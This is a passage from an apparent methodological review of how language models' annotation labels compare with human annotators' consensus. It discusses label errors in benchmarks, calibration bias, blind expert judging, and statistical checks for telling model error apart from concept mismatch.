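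These three codes are therefore suggestive examples of a shared human bias. They do not prove it.

### Codes that needed a person's judgement

The expert usually sided with the annotators on the code "tiered scaffolding", which means giving pupils at different levels different amounts of support. The expert preferred the annotator's set of codes 86% of the time when only the annotator had used this code, and the model's set 27% of the time when only the model had used it.

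Summative assessments, which measure what pupils have learned by the end of a course or unit, show much the same pattern. Teachers also use formative assessments, which check understanding during teaching. A teacher who asks for ten questions on photosynthesis could want either, and only the context shows which. The team found that the models applied codes like these too freely because they could not reliably infer a purpose the teacher had not stated.

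These results are stronger than those in the models' favour. With nine cases of each kind, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the 54 points for summative assessments about three times in 100, and one as large as the 59 points for tiered scaffolding less than once in 100. The results also answer the objection that the expert may simply have preferred longer sets of codes. That preference would have favoured the three stronger models, which assigned between 1.64 and 2.10 codes per message, compared with the annotators' average of 1.52. But an expert with that preference would not have rejected most of the models' additional uses of "tiered scaffolding".

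The team sorts 49 of the codes into four groups. It would leave 12 to models because the expert preferred how models applied them, reserve 15 for people, automate six, and have models share the work on 16. With so few cases per code, another sample would probably move many codes to a different group.

### How calibration can create a shared bias

Training annotators together can raise their agreement by helping them understand the codebook. It can also raise agreement by teaching them shared habits that the codebook doesn't support.

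Suppose the annotators discuss a request for a week of lessons and decide that a week is too short to be a unit. They will then leave the code off all such messages, and they will agree with each other because of that decision. A model that has only the codebook may count a week as a unit. An expert who was not at the meeting may do the same, and would then prefer the model's labels. These annotators would be faithfully following their own convention, whereas Cisco's annotators often forgot the written rule or replaced it with something simpler.

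The three annotators had plenty of opportunity to develop such conventions. Liu and colleagues report that most disagreements during calibration were about the boundaries between neighbouring codes, where a group has to settle on a convention. The figures give this account only limited support. If neighbouring codes had caused most of the disagreement, merging them into broader categories should have raised agreement considerably, but similarity stayed between 0.46 and 0.55 whether the researchers compared codes, categories or the six broadest domains.

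Calibration also improved the codebook. The annotators kept finding messages that fit no existing code, so they added five codes, including ones for classroom management and school district finance. None of these came from the models' proposals, although the models had processed many more exchanges. Discussion can therefore make labels more valid as well as more uniform.

The team could test whether the calibration meetings created the narrow reading of unit planning by training two groups of annotators separately with the same codebook. If annotators agreed within each group but not between the groups, the meetings would be the likely cause.

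Claude models proposed many of the codebook's original labels, which might also have made the labels easier for later Claude models to apply. Claude Opus did come first, but the expert preferred Claude Haiku less often than any other model, so any advantage was small.

The comparison's greatest weakness is its reliance on one expert. The team acknowledges that another person with a doctorate and teaching experience might have endorsed the annotators' reading of unit planning. Nobody can look up whether a message "really" asks for a unit plan. Blinding kept the expert from favouring people or machines, but it cannot show that the expert read the codebook correctly.

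### Physics answers that experts could check

In physics, experts can settle a disagreement by working through the calculation again. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists who had already worked out the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and run its own calculations, solved 49.

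At first the researchers thought the model had failed several more. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected these, the model's answer was right in every case.

This is better evidence against a human answer than the education expert's preference, because the people who made the mistakes could see where they had gone wrong. But it is not an example of a mistaken consensus, since each answer came from the specialist who contributed the problem.

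*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit, in which physicists re-examined six widely used physics benchmarks and found faulty answers and faulty scoring. In three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and examinations, they reviewed 152 cases that had been counted as failures for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had made a mistake in only four. In the others, the question or its official answer was defective, or the scoring software had rejected a correct answer. For one problem about the tension in a rope, the software rejected P/(3√6) because the official answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

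The figure of four in 152 does not mean that answer keys are usually wrong, because for these benchmarks Ansari and colleagues selected questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. Faulty keys are more likely among questions that a strong model repeatedly fails. They did not look for wrong official answers that the model had matched, so the audit could raise the model's score but not lower it. The corrected scores also leave out many questions. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by specialists, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116.

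An answer key that people have already checked thoroughly is much more likely to be right when models disagree with it. For *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems, researchers looked for problems on which two fairly small models agreed with each other and contradicted the key. They independently derived the answers to 157 of these problems and confirmed an error in the key in only six, or about 4%. Two models that agree can easily share a mistake, as Kohli's study of nine models also found. A disagreement is a reason to check the key, but how often the check finds an error depends on the quality of both the key and the models.

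### Wrong labels in language datasets

Most labelling tasks leave more room for interpretation than physics but less than teachers' messages. Whether one text supports a claim in another partly depends on interpretation, but some answers are plainly wrong. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) checked four datasets of this kind in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* In one, a passage described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally labelled as unsupported by the passage.

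The researchers combined the answers of four now outdated models and picked out the examples where the combined answer contradicted the original label. Two of the researchers then judged these examples again without seeing either label. They found that between 6.2% and 21.2% of the sampled labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. The models had disagreed with about 182 of the 640 labels, and the researchers sided with the models in about 84 of those cases (46%). Among these disagreements, when the models' confidence was above 95%, the original label was wrong more than two thirds of the time. This supports the suspicion that some of the confident "errors" in the toxicity study were correct answers scored against wrong labels.

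The corrections changed the models' ranking. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on other examples from the same datasets, fell from second to eighth of nine models. It had probably learned some of the datasets' errors and been marked correct for repeating them.

Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it, so any mistake that the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the data. The two researchers' kappa was 0.49 when they worked separately and 0.85 after they had discussed their differences. Some of that increase must have come from spotting slips, and some may have come from settling on a common reading, as in the calibration of the teachers' annotators. Given the initial 0.49, a second education expert might also have judged the teachers' messages quite differently.

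Without blinding, a check of this kind can become circular. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes two people who re-judged labels for hallucination (statements a model has made up). They first worked independently, then met to review the original labels and two models' predictions. If they still disagreed, a majority of five votes decided the label, and two of those votes came from the models. The researchers then scored the models against labels that the models' own predictions had helped to determine.

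An independent expert can also confirm the annotators' labels. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. An expert who had not seen their answers relabelled 120 of the comments and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowdworkers had been unanimous. The expert agreed with individual crowdworkers more (average kappa 0.65) than the crowdworkers agreed with one another (0.47), so the majority label was evidently more reliable than any one person's answer.

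The task's design probably contributed to this result. The crowdworkers and the expert answered the same two questions, whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. In a pilot that asked for a single overall judgement, the crowdworkers' kappa was only 0.175. An expert has much less room for a different reading when answering two narrow questions than when choosing among 72 codes.

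## How often models disagree where people agree

Measuring how often models contradict people who agree with one another takes many tasks with the same design, not just one label or dataset. The results must also separate the texts on which people agreed from those on which they disagreed. The best study of this kind suggests that such contradictions do occur but are uncommon. When three annotators all gave a text the same label, the average model gave the opposite one about 8% of the time. The rate can be far higher for a particular concept.

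### Fourteen tasks and 13 models

Nakamura and colleagues relabelled 14 political science tasks, each with one yes/no concept, such as negative campaigning, taxes or moral rhetoric, and a random sample of 100 texts. Three researchers annotated the texts with the same codebooks that the 13 models received. The models ranged from Mistral 7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both 2026). The researchers divided the tasks by whether agreement among the annotators (alpha) was above or below 0.4.

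| Tasks | Average alpha among annotators | Average alpha between a model and the annotators, without Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven more reliable | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven less reliable | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Apart from Mistral 7B, the models agreed with an annotator about as well as another annotator did. But alpha, which measures how well the annotators agreed with each other, was above the usual minimum of 0.67 on only three of the 14 tasks, so most tasks had no firm consensus for a model to contradict.

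To compare easy and hard texts, the researchers set aside one of the three annotators and checked whether the other two agreed. If they did, the text counted as clear. The researchers then recorded how often each model matched the annotator they had set aside, and repeated this for each annotator. In the more reliable tasks, the models' average agreement with that annotator was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts where the other two disagreed. In the less reliable tasks, it was 0.81 and 0.65.

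Texts that divided the annotators also tended to divide the models. In one speech to the United Nations, a representative of the Maldives said climate change threatened the country's existence. The codebook for "climate security" listed existential harm as a borderline case but did not say how to label it. Five specialists who labelled texts on climate security or fiscal policy had the same difficulty. They agreed with one another on 93% of the texts the models agreed on most, but on only 60% of those the models agreed on least.

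The study also recruited 165 American crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one task. Half of the texts were those the models had agreed on most, and half were those they had agreed on least. The crowd workers had an average alpha of 0.20 with the three annotators, compared with 0.33 for the models, and the models were closer to the annotators in 11 of the 14 tasks.

*CulturalRiddles* (2026) reports similar results for grading answers to riddles. Two people agreed on whether an answer was correct with a kappa of 0.80, and judge models (models that grade texts) agreed with them at 0.79 to 0.81. The two people disagreed on 27% of the answers where the judge models disagreed with each other, and on about 3% of the rest.

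### What the disagreement on clear texts contains

An agreement of 0.89 means the model and the annotator differed on 11% of clear cases. A text was clear if two annotators agreed on it, so the third may have disagreed with them. We can estimate how often this happened from the published counts.

In the more reliable tasks, all three annotators agreed on 565 texts and split two to one on 135. If each annotator is set aside in turn, a unanimous text gives three clear cases, in which the other two agree, and a split text gives one. That makes 3 × 565 + 135 = 1,830 clear cases, and in 135 of them (7%) the annotator set aside disagreed with the other two.

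When the two remaining annotators disagree, the one set aside always belongs to the majority, so the 0.66 means that the models sided with the majority on 66% of the split texts. At that rate, the model agreed with two annotators in about 89 of the 135 cases and lost a point for disagreeing with the third. The models disagreed with the annotator set aside in about 201 clear cases. Subtracting the 89 leaves about 112 in which they contradicted all three annotators, or 7% of the 1,695 unanimous cases. The same calculation gives about 10% for the less reliable tasks.

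The models tended to contradict the annotators on the same texts. When one model contradicted all three annotators, a second did so roughly 40% of the time. As a result, two models picked at random gave different labels to about 8% of the unanimous texts in the more reliable tasks, rather than the 12% or so expected if their contradictions had been independent. The models may have shared an error on those texts, followed a rule that all three annotators overlooked, or interpreted the concept differently. Nakamura and colleagues did not sort the cases by cause.

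The estimates depend on who the annotators were. They were not trained together, which made the comparison fair to the models, but Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. The annotators also designed the study. They drafted the codebooks with GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, but checked every part against the original articles.

A check with codebooks written by other researchers gave similar results for the stronger models. For nostalgia in party manifestos, GPT-5.5 had an average alpha of 0.54 with the original annotators, who averaged 0.56 with one another. Much smaller models had done poorly on the Pakistan codebook in *Codebook LLMs*. On that codebook, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had alphas of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while the three political scientists averaged 0.46.

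### Rewriting an unclear codebook

If an unclear rule causes disagreement, a clearer one should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on a task with an alpha of only 0.27. Annotators read advice that American officials had given during Cold War crises and had to decide whether each text was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. One of the researchers rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for texts that mixed the two subjects.

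When the same annotators relabelled the same texts, their alpha rose to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed with them more, and several scored between 0.54 and 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them.

The annotators had seen the texts before, and one of them had written the new rules, so familiarity may explain part of their improvement. It can't explain the results for crowd workers, who were randomly assigned to the old or the new codebook. Their alpha was 0.05 with the old codebook and 0.36 with the new one. Their agreement with the three annotators rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance.

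It is less clear which part of the revision helped. The codebook that the appendix presents as the original already contains nearly all the rules in the new one, and the main addition is four example texts. Either the examples produced most of the improvement or the appendix doesn't show the codebook that the annotators first used. For texts that stay ambiguous even under a good codebook, the researchers suggest reporting a range of results, which they call ambiguity-aware bounds.

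The researchers could tell from the low alpha that this codebook needed work. Inter-annotator agreement can't reveal such a problem when annotators agree with one another and only the model disagrees.

### How an overall figure hides errors on clear texts

Overall agreement can make a poor model look like a good annotator. Suppose two annotators give each of 100 comments a yes/no label, and they agree on 60 and disagree on 40. A model must match exactly one of them on each disputed comment, so if it favours neither, it matches each on 20. If it also matches them on 40 of the 60 comments they agreed on, it agrees with each annotator on 60 comments, as often as they agree with each other, even though it contradicted both on a third of the comments they agreed on.

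Correcting for chance does not reveal the model's weakness. If everyone says yes to half the comments, all three pairs have a kappa of 0.20. The weakness shows up only when fewer comments are disputed.

| Clear comments | Disputed comments | Annotators agree with each other | Model agrees with each annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| 80 | 20 | 80% | 63% |
| 90 | 10 | 90% | 65% |

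In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) found this effect in real data and then reproduced it in a simulation with random labels. In two of their datasets, MNLI and SNLI, five people had judged whether the first sentence of a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. On one part of MNLI, alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority label and Claude 3 Sonnet, a now outdated model. Yet when all five people agreed, Claude gave a different answer 11% of the time. On SNLI it did so 20% of the time, although the two alphas were close, at 0.68 and 0.63.

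Elangovan and colleagues compare the model's alpha on these unanimous items with the people's alpha of 1. That comparison is too strict, because selecting items on which all five people agreed guarantees an alpha of 1, and a sixth person would not have matched them every time. A fairer test sets one person aside and measures how often that person and the model each match the others when the others all agree. We can estimate this from the published shares of items with five or four matching labels, and do the same for the political science tasks.

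| Dataset and model | Others who agreed | One more person gave their label | Model gave their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reliable political science tasks, average of 13 models | 2 | 93% | 91% |
| Less reliable political science tasks, average of 13 models | 2 | 84% | 86% |
| MNLI, Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 | 92% | 88% |
| SNLI, Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 | 91% | 80% |

When people agreed with each other in the political science tasks, the average model disagreed with them about as often as another person did. On SNLI, Claude did so about twice as often as another person. One possible reason is that models label too many sentence pairs as contradictions, as Kohli later found. But Elangovan and colleagues also reused prompts written for a different model, and better prompts might have narrowed the gap.

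*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), a study from the freelance marketplace Upwork, also divides its results by human agreement. The researchers hired professional writers to compose dialogues and had models write alternative replies. Five annotators rated each alternative on qualities such as how closely its content matched the writer's own reply. The researchers then checked how well judge models matched the most common human rating.

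| Annotators who gave the most common rating | Judge using a scale from 1 to 5 | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Three or four of five | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The judges did best on the items where all five annotators agreed, about a quarter of the total. This fits the finding that people and models struggle with the same texts. But some of the unanimous items must have been very easy, because the researchers had added random replies and close rephrasings of the writer's reply as checks, and the annotators agreed most on those. The scores appear to be shares of items. If so, the judge using the five-point scale still chose a different rating from the annotators on 37% of the unanimous items.

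A model can miss the exact rating because it uses the scale differently from people. Elangovan and colleagues found an example in SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coherence. For coherence, Mistral Large 2's alpha with the experts' median rating was 0.49 overall but only 0.35 where all three experts agreed. The model hardly ever gave a 5, while the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. Its ranking of the summaries was at least as close to the experts' on the unanimous items as overall, so the low alpha is probably due to the model applying a stricter standard for a 5.

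### Two panels with opposite verdicts on one model

SummEval also has ratings of the same summaries by five crowdworkers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used them to test whether a judge model's agreement with people depends on which people rate the summaries. The judges, six sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, rated every summary on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan calculated the correlation between each judge's ratings and each panel's average, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

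| Ratings compared | Correlation across the four qualities |
|---|---|
| Largest judge and the experts | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| Largest judge and the crowdworkers | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Experts and the crowdworkers | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.61 to 0.63 |

The model looked reasonably good when compared with the experts but disagreed almost completely with the crowdworkers, who agreed fairly well with each other. From the smallest judge model to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the average correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05. The experts couldn't predict the crowd ratings either, so the result doesn't point to a weakness specific to the model.

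Both panels would pass a reliability check. Narayanan estimates that the crowdworkers' average coherence ratings would correlate at 0.83 with those of a second panel of the same kind, compared with 0.79 for the experts. The experts had an advantage, however, because they saw one another's scores before rating the summaries a second time. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71, while the crowdworkers reached 0.49 in a single round.

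SummEval is meant to compare summarization systems, but the crowdworkers' ratings did not distinguish between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries. Differences between systems explained about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' average ratings, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. Differences between articles explained only 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' average ratings, and chance alone would account for about 6%. Most of what the crowdworkers agreed on must have differed between summaries of the same article, contrary to Narayanan's conclusion that they were responding to something all the summaries of an article shared. It had almost nothing to do with the summaries' length or any quality the experts rated.

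One possible explanation is an error in the data. If somebody had attached the crowd ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another and their ratings would still vary by article, but they would match neither the experts nor the judge. Narayanan checked the data by recalculating each panel's published alpha, but this kind of mix-up would not change alpha. Asking new crowdworkers to rate a few dozen of the summaries could rule this out. If the ratings are attached to the right summaries, SummEval contains the most extreme case of annotators who agree with one another and disagree with a model, and nobody knows what those annotators were rating.

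### One concept among many

An average over many tasks can hide one concept that models label differently from annotators. If a model agrees with annotators on 92% of texts in 13 tasks and on 60% in a fourteenth, its average is still about 90%. In the Icelandic study, "sympathy" was one of 25 labels, so it had even less influence on the average.

An average over texts can also hide a mismatch, especially when a label is rare. Judging by the agreement and alpha for "Western dysfunction", one of the political science concepts, the annotators said yes to about a tenth of the texts. A model that labelled every text "no" would have agreed with them on about 90% of the texts without recognising the concept. The averages of 0.89 and 0.81 on clear texts are not corrected for chance, so they could include failures of this kind.

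The models may apply the concept of "Western dysfunction" differently from people. The task was to decide whether descriptions of state-media videos claimed that Western democracies were unstable, racist, violent or failing. On the 20 texts that the crowd workers labelled, the crowd workers' average alpha with the annotators was 0.43, while the models' was 0.22. But 20 texts is a very small sample, and half of them were texts on which the models had disagreed with one another. The three annotators did not agree closely with one another either, with an alpha of 0.39 on the full 100 texts.

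Even the full sample is too small to settle such questions for one model and one concept. The annotators were unanimous on about 72 texts per task. If a model contradicted them on 8% of those, the 95% interval would run from roughly 4% to 17%.

Some studies show clear failures on single items. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), annotators and seven models looked for six kinds of synchronised behaviour in ethnographic texts. People agreed almost perfectly on synchronous singing, with a kappa of 0.92, but the models' average F1 for it was only 0.57. This was their best result of the six, but they still missed many cases or raised many false alarms where people had little doubt. The models' average kappa with one another was about 0.27, so they did not share a different idea of synchronous singing and were probably just making mistakes.

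*Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) compared models' answers with human answers on each question of a checklist for judging research papers. Agreement varied widely between questions, and on several it was low to moderate for every model. The researchers used the results for each question to identify which ones to revise. An average over the whole checklist would have hidden these differences.

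The low overall rate in the political science tasks also reflects the study's design. Nakamura and colleagues gave the annotators and the models the same texts and written rules, and the annotators had no chance to develop their own conventions. In several of the strongest cases of disagreement, the model had less to work from than people did. The annotators of the Fox News comments had practised together, and some comments made sense only with the article. The annotators of the teachers' messages had met to settle their differences. A rate of 7% to 10% is therefore a reasonable expectation only when people and models work from the same information.

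## How to find the cause of a disagreement, and when consensus can stand as ground truth

Researchers can use five checks, starting with the one that takes the least work, to find out why a model disagrees with annotators who agree with one another. The table lists what to expect if the cause is model error, a concept mismatch, a bias the annotators share, or a statistical artefact.

| Check | Model error | Concept mismatch | Shared bias | Statistical artefact |
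|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have people label more texts in common | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap shrinks |
| Compare the labels the model missed with those it added | Usually some of each | Nearly all of one kind | Nearly all of one kind | No stable pattern |
| Ask each side to define the word | Similar definitions | Different definitions | Similar definitions | Similar definitions |
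| Relabel under a narrow and a broad definition | Gap remains under one or both | Gap closes under both | Gap usually remains under both | Little gap under either |
| Send disputed texts to a blind judge | Judge prefers the annotators' labels | Preference depends on the definition the judge receives | Judge prefers the model's labels | Few disputes to send |

Of the 100 blog comments, annotators A and B each marked 20 as sympathetic, with 18 in common. The model marked all 20 of A's and 40 others. Kappa was 0.88 between the annotators and 0.29 between A and the model.

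### Whether the gap is real and runs one way

With 100 shared comments, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 0.99 for the annotators' kappa and 0.17 to 0.41 for the model's. The intervals are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be an artefact. Ten shared comments would not be enough, because changing one or two labels could change kappa a lot.

Adding more texts doesn't help if the annotators agree because they know each other well or settled their doubts together. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-labelling program, Krippendorff warns that such agreement is deceptively high.

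New annotators can show whether other people share A and B's narrow reading. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the model's instructions to two people who did not help produce the ground truth. If new annotators also mark about 20 comments, others share the narrow reading. If they mark about 60, A and B have probably developed a private convention.

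Xu and colleagues also use the newcomers to estimate how much of the model's error comes from the task itself. If the newcomers depart from the ground truth on a share *h* of the texts and the model on a share *m*, the task's part is

m × h / (h + m)

With *h* at 4% and *m* at 40%, the formula attributes 3.6 percentage points to the task and 36.4 to the model. This division is somewhat arbitrary. If the people and the model both got the same 20% of texts wrong, the formula would still attribute half of the model's errors to the model. It also assumes that the ground truth is correct, so if the newcomers share a bias with A and B, the model's correct answers count as errors.

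The second check is the direction of the differences. The model missed none of A's 20 comments and added 40 of the other 80. Rates matter more than counts, because a rare label leaves more room for additions than for misses. A model that mislabelled 40% of comments at random would add about 32 and miss about eight. The chance of it missing none is only about 4 in 100,000, so these differences are not random. The other model in the example missed 11 of A's comments and added 11, which a broader or narrower reading can't explain by itself.

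A one-way difference can still have several causes. The model may apply the label too readily, or the annotators may overlook one kind of comment. The researchers therefore need to read the 40 extra comments. Suppose that 36 of them wish somebody luck before an exam or an operation.

### Definitions and relabelling

Researchers should ask A and B separately what "sympathetic" means, before they discuss it, and ask the model in a new conversation that doesn't contain its labels. Asking about specific cases is more useful than asking for a general definition. A definition like "showing kindness to someone in difficulty" fits either reading, but A, B and the model have to choose a reading to say whether "good luck tomorrow" counts.

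The answers are only a guide to what to test next, since people and models don't always label as they say they do. Some distinctions are also clearly defined but impossible to apply. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, describe annotators who had to identify the medical relation in a sentence. "Cause" meant that one thing was enough to bring about another, and "side effect" that a drug might lead to a condition. One sentence said that patients given a certain drug showed signs of a disease, and most experts could not tell which relation it expressed.

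The fourth check gives the annotators and the model the same written definitions, first a narrow one and then a broad one, much like the test with competing definitions of protest. Half of the annotators should start with the broad one, in case the first definition affects how they apply the second. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes vagueness, where the concept is poorly defined, from ambiguity, where the task lacks context. A better definition fixes only vagueness, so both sides also need the same context.

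Suppose the results are as follows.

| Instruction | A marks | Model marks | Both mark | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "sympathetic" alone | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0.29 |
| Narrow: responds to a misfortune that has already happened | 20 | 23 | 19 | 0.85 |
| Broad: also wishes somebody well before a difficulty | 58 | 60 | 56 | 0.88 |

The number of disagreements falls from 40 to five under the narrow definition and six under the broad one, so most of them came from a concept mismatch. If the model had marked 60 comments under both definitions, the number would have fallen only under the broad one, which would suggest that the model had ignored the narrow definition.

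The result is harder to interpret when the gap remains under both definitions. Suppose instead that the 40 extra comments offered condolences to politicians, and that A and B never think of kindness to a politician as sympathy. They would mark 20 comments under either definition, the model would mark 60, and kappa would stay at 0.29. But the figures would be the same if those condolences were sarcastic and the model had read them as sincere.

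### A blind judge for the remaining disputes

A judge who reads the comments without knowing who gave which label can tell these two explanations apart, as the education expert did with the teachers' messages. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah et al., 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, reports that people who check a model's suggestions tend to confirm plausible ones because disagreeing takes more work. Hiding who gave each label removes only part of this problem, so it is safer to have the judge label each comment before seeing either answer.

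If the judge agreed with the model on 30 of the 40 comments about politicians, the 95% interval for that share would be 59% to 87%, which favours the explanation that A and B share a bias. Several judges are better than one, and at least some should come from outside A and B's group. The judges should also see comments on which A, B and the model all agree, because people and models can make the same mistake.

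In the version with good-luck wishes, only five disagreements remain under the narrow definition. The judge might find that three of the model's four extra comments were sarcastic and that the fourth was a real condolence that both annotators had missed. Of the original 40 disagreements, 36 would then come from the meaning of the word, three from the model's mistakes and one from the annotators'.

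The judge needs to know which definition to apply, because the model was right about the 36 good-luck wishes under the broad definition and wrong under the narrow one. More labelling cannot settle which definition the study should have used.

### What agreement is evidence of

Krippendorff distinguishes three kinds of reliability. Stability means that one annotator gives the same labels twice, replicability that independent annotators give the same labels, and accuracy that the labels match a trusted standard. Accuracy is the strongest of the three, but a trusted standard rarely exists, and researchers would have little need for annotators if it did. They therefore measure replicability. According to Krippendorff, annotators' "uncommon prejudices" reduce replicability, but a prejudice they all share does not.

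Annotators' consensus is more reliable when their errors are independent. Suppose two annotators each give the correct yes/no label to 90% of texts. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of the texts, and nearly 99% of the labels they agree on are correct. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every text, but only 90% of the labels are correct.

Aroyo and Welty object to the idea that every text has one correct label. They argue that truth outside mathematics is relative and "most closely related to agreement and consensus". They propose having many people label each sentence and keeping all the answers. One of their example sentences says that when antibiotics were scarce, DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus. People disagreed about whether this means that antibiotics treat typhus. Another calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and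 everybody gave the same answer. Aroyo and Welty would give the second sentence more weight when training or testing a model.

This is a sensible way to treat texts that divide people, but it doesn't help when a model contradicts a unanimous crowd. If 15 people all deny that "good luck tomorrow" is sympathetic, the comment looks perfectly clear, and if truth is consensus, it is hard to say what it would mean for them to be wrong. Aroyo and Welty do not hold this view consistently. They report an accuracy of 0.81 for the crowd and 0.79 for medical experts, and they criticise experts for seeing relations that the sentences did not express. Both the accuracy figures and the criticism need a standard other than those experts' agreement.

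Munir and colleagues describe ground truth as something that research teams manufacture, partly by deciding whom to recruit. This is a useful warning about unanimity, because a team can produce it by recruiting similar people. But their own review needed a single decision on each paper. A paper moved past the first screening if two of three reviewers agreed to include it, and the team discussed other cases until it reached a consensus. This was reasonable because the team had written the inclusion criteria and could decide how to apply them.

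### Three things a label can record

Whether annotators can all be wrong depends on what researchers want the label to record: ordinary usage, a stipulated rule, or a fact independent of both.

| Target | Question about a comment | What consensus establishes | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary usage | Would English speakers call it sympathetic? | Nearly everything, if the annotators represent those speakers | Different answers from a larger sample |
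| A stipulated rule | Does it meet the codebook's definition? | That people read the rule in the same way | The wording of the rule |
| An independent fact | Did the writer mean it sincerely? | Only that the answer is more or less likely | The writer's own account, or other evidence |

The case for treating consensus as ground truth is strongest when the question is about ordinary usage. Whether "sympathy" is the right word for a good-luck wish depends only on how competent speakers use it. If nearly all of them don't use it for such a wish, a model that does has the usage wrong, however reasonable its definition. Nakamura and colleagues, drawing on Krippendorff, make the related point that texts in general get their meaning from their readers.

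This defence requires a good sample of speakers. If two randomly chosen speakers give the same answer, the 95% lower bound on the share of all speakers who would give it is only 22%. If 15 do, the bound is 82%. In Aroyo and Welty's medical tasks, the spread of answers also stabilised at about 15 annotators per sentence. Shared usage doesn't make every label correct, either. Someone who mistakes a sarcastic comment for a condolence has misread it, and would probably withdraw the label after seeing the rest of the thread.

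An annotation rule can override ordinary usage. Aroyo and Welty cite a manual that told annotators to treat geographic relations as static. When a sentence said that Monica Lewinsky had come "here" to escape the chaos in the nation's capital, annotators had to label her as located in the capital. Aroyo and Welty conclude that detailed rules can raise agreement without improving quality. The label is absurd as an account of how people read the sentence, but it applies the manual correctly, and annotators would be wrong to reject it even if they all agreed. When the rules don't cover a case, consensus shows only how people handle it without them.

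Consensus about an independent fact is evidence, and its strength depends on what the annotators know and whether they make the same mistakes. The annotators also have to answer the right question. In one of Aroyo and Welty's examples, a sentence said that a physician had identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts knew that haemophilia causes the disease, so they labelled the sentence as saying so, although it didn't. The crowd, which knew less, read it more literally.

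A label can also shift from measuring one thing to measuring another without anyone noticing. Aroyo and Welty suggest that annotators would have called Osama bin Laden a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001, and that both labels were valid in their time. Both are valid if the label records what people called him. But if a codebook defines a terrorist by what a person has done, the change in opinion doesn't affect who meets the definition.

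### Correcting a model with a small expert sample

Researchers often need an overall figure, such as the share of sympathetic comments in a large collection, more than they need every label to be right. They can let a model label everything, have experts label a random sample, and use the sample to correct the total:

corrected share = model's share + average of (expert label − model label) in the sample

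Suppose a model marks 60% of 10,000 comments as sympathetic. Experts label 500 of the 10,000 and mark 20% as sympathetic, all of which the model also marked. The experts' rate on this sample is 40 points below the model's, so the corrected share for all 10,000 comments is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 24%.

If the experts are right, their 500 labels are enough to correct the figure obtained from 10,000 poor ones. But suppose the study's definition includes good-luck wishes and the experts leave them out, as A and B do. The correction then replaces a figure that was about right with one that is 40 points too low, and the narrow interval makes the wrong figure look precise. Labelling more comments would only narrow the interval further around that figure.

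Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, two methods that Nakamura and colleagues discuss, make corrections of this kind. Both assume that each text has one true label and that the experts can supply it. One variant is meant to allow for doubt about the label. It repeatedly picks one annotator's label at random for each text and recalculates the result, so disagreement among annotators widens the interval. But where they all agree, every draw gives the same label, so a bias they share does not widen it.

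### Bounds for ambiguous texts

Nakamura and colleagues drop the assumption that every text has one true label. Their ambiguity-aware bounds give the range of results that the ambiguous texts allow. If Yᵢ is 1 when text *i* has the label and 0 otherwise, the share of texts with the label is

θ = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ

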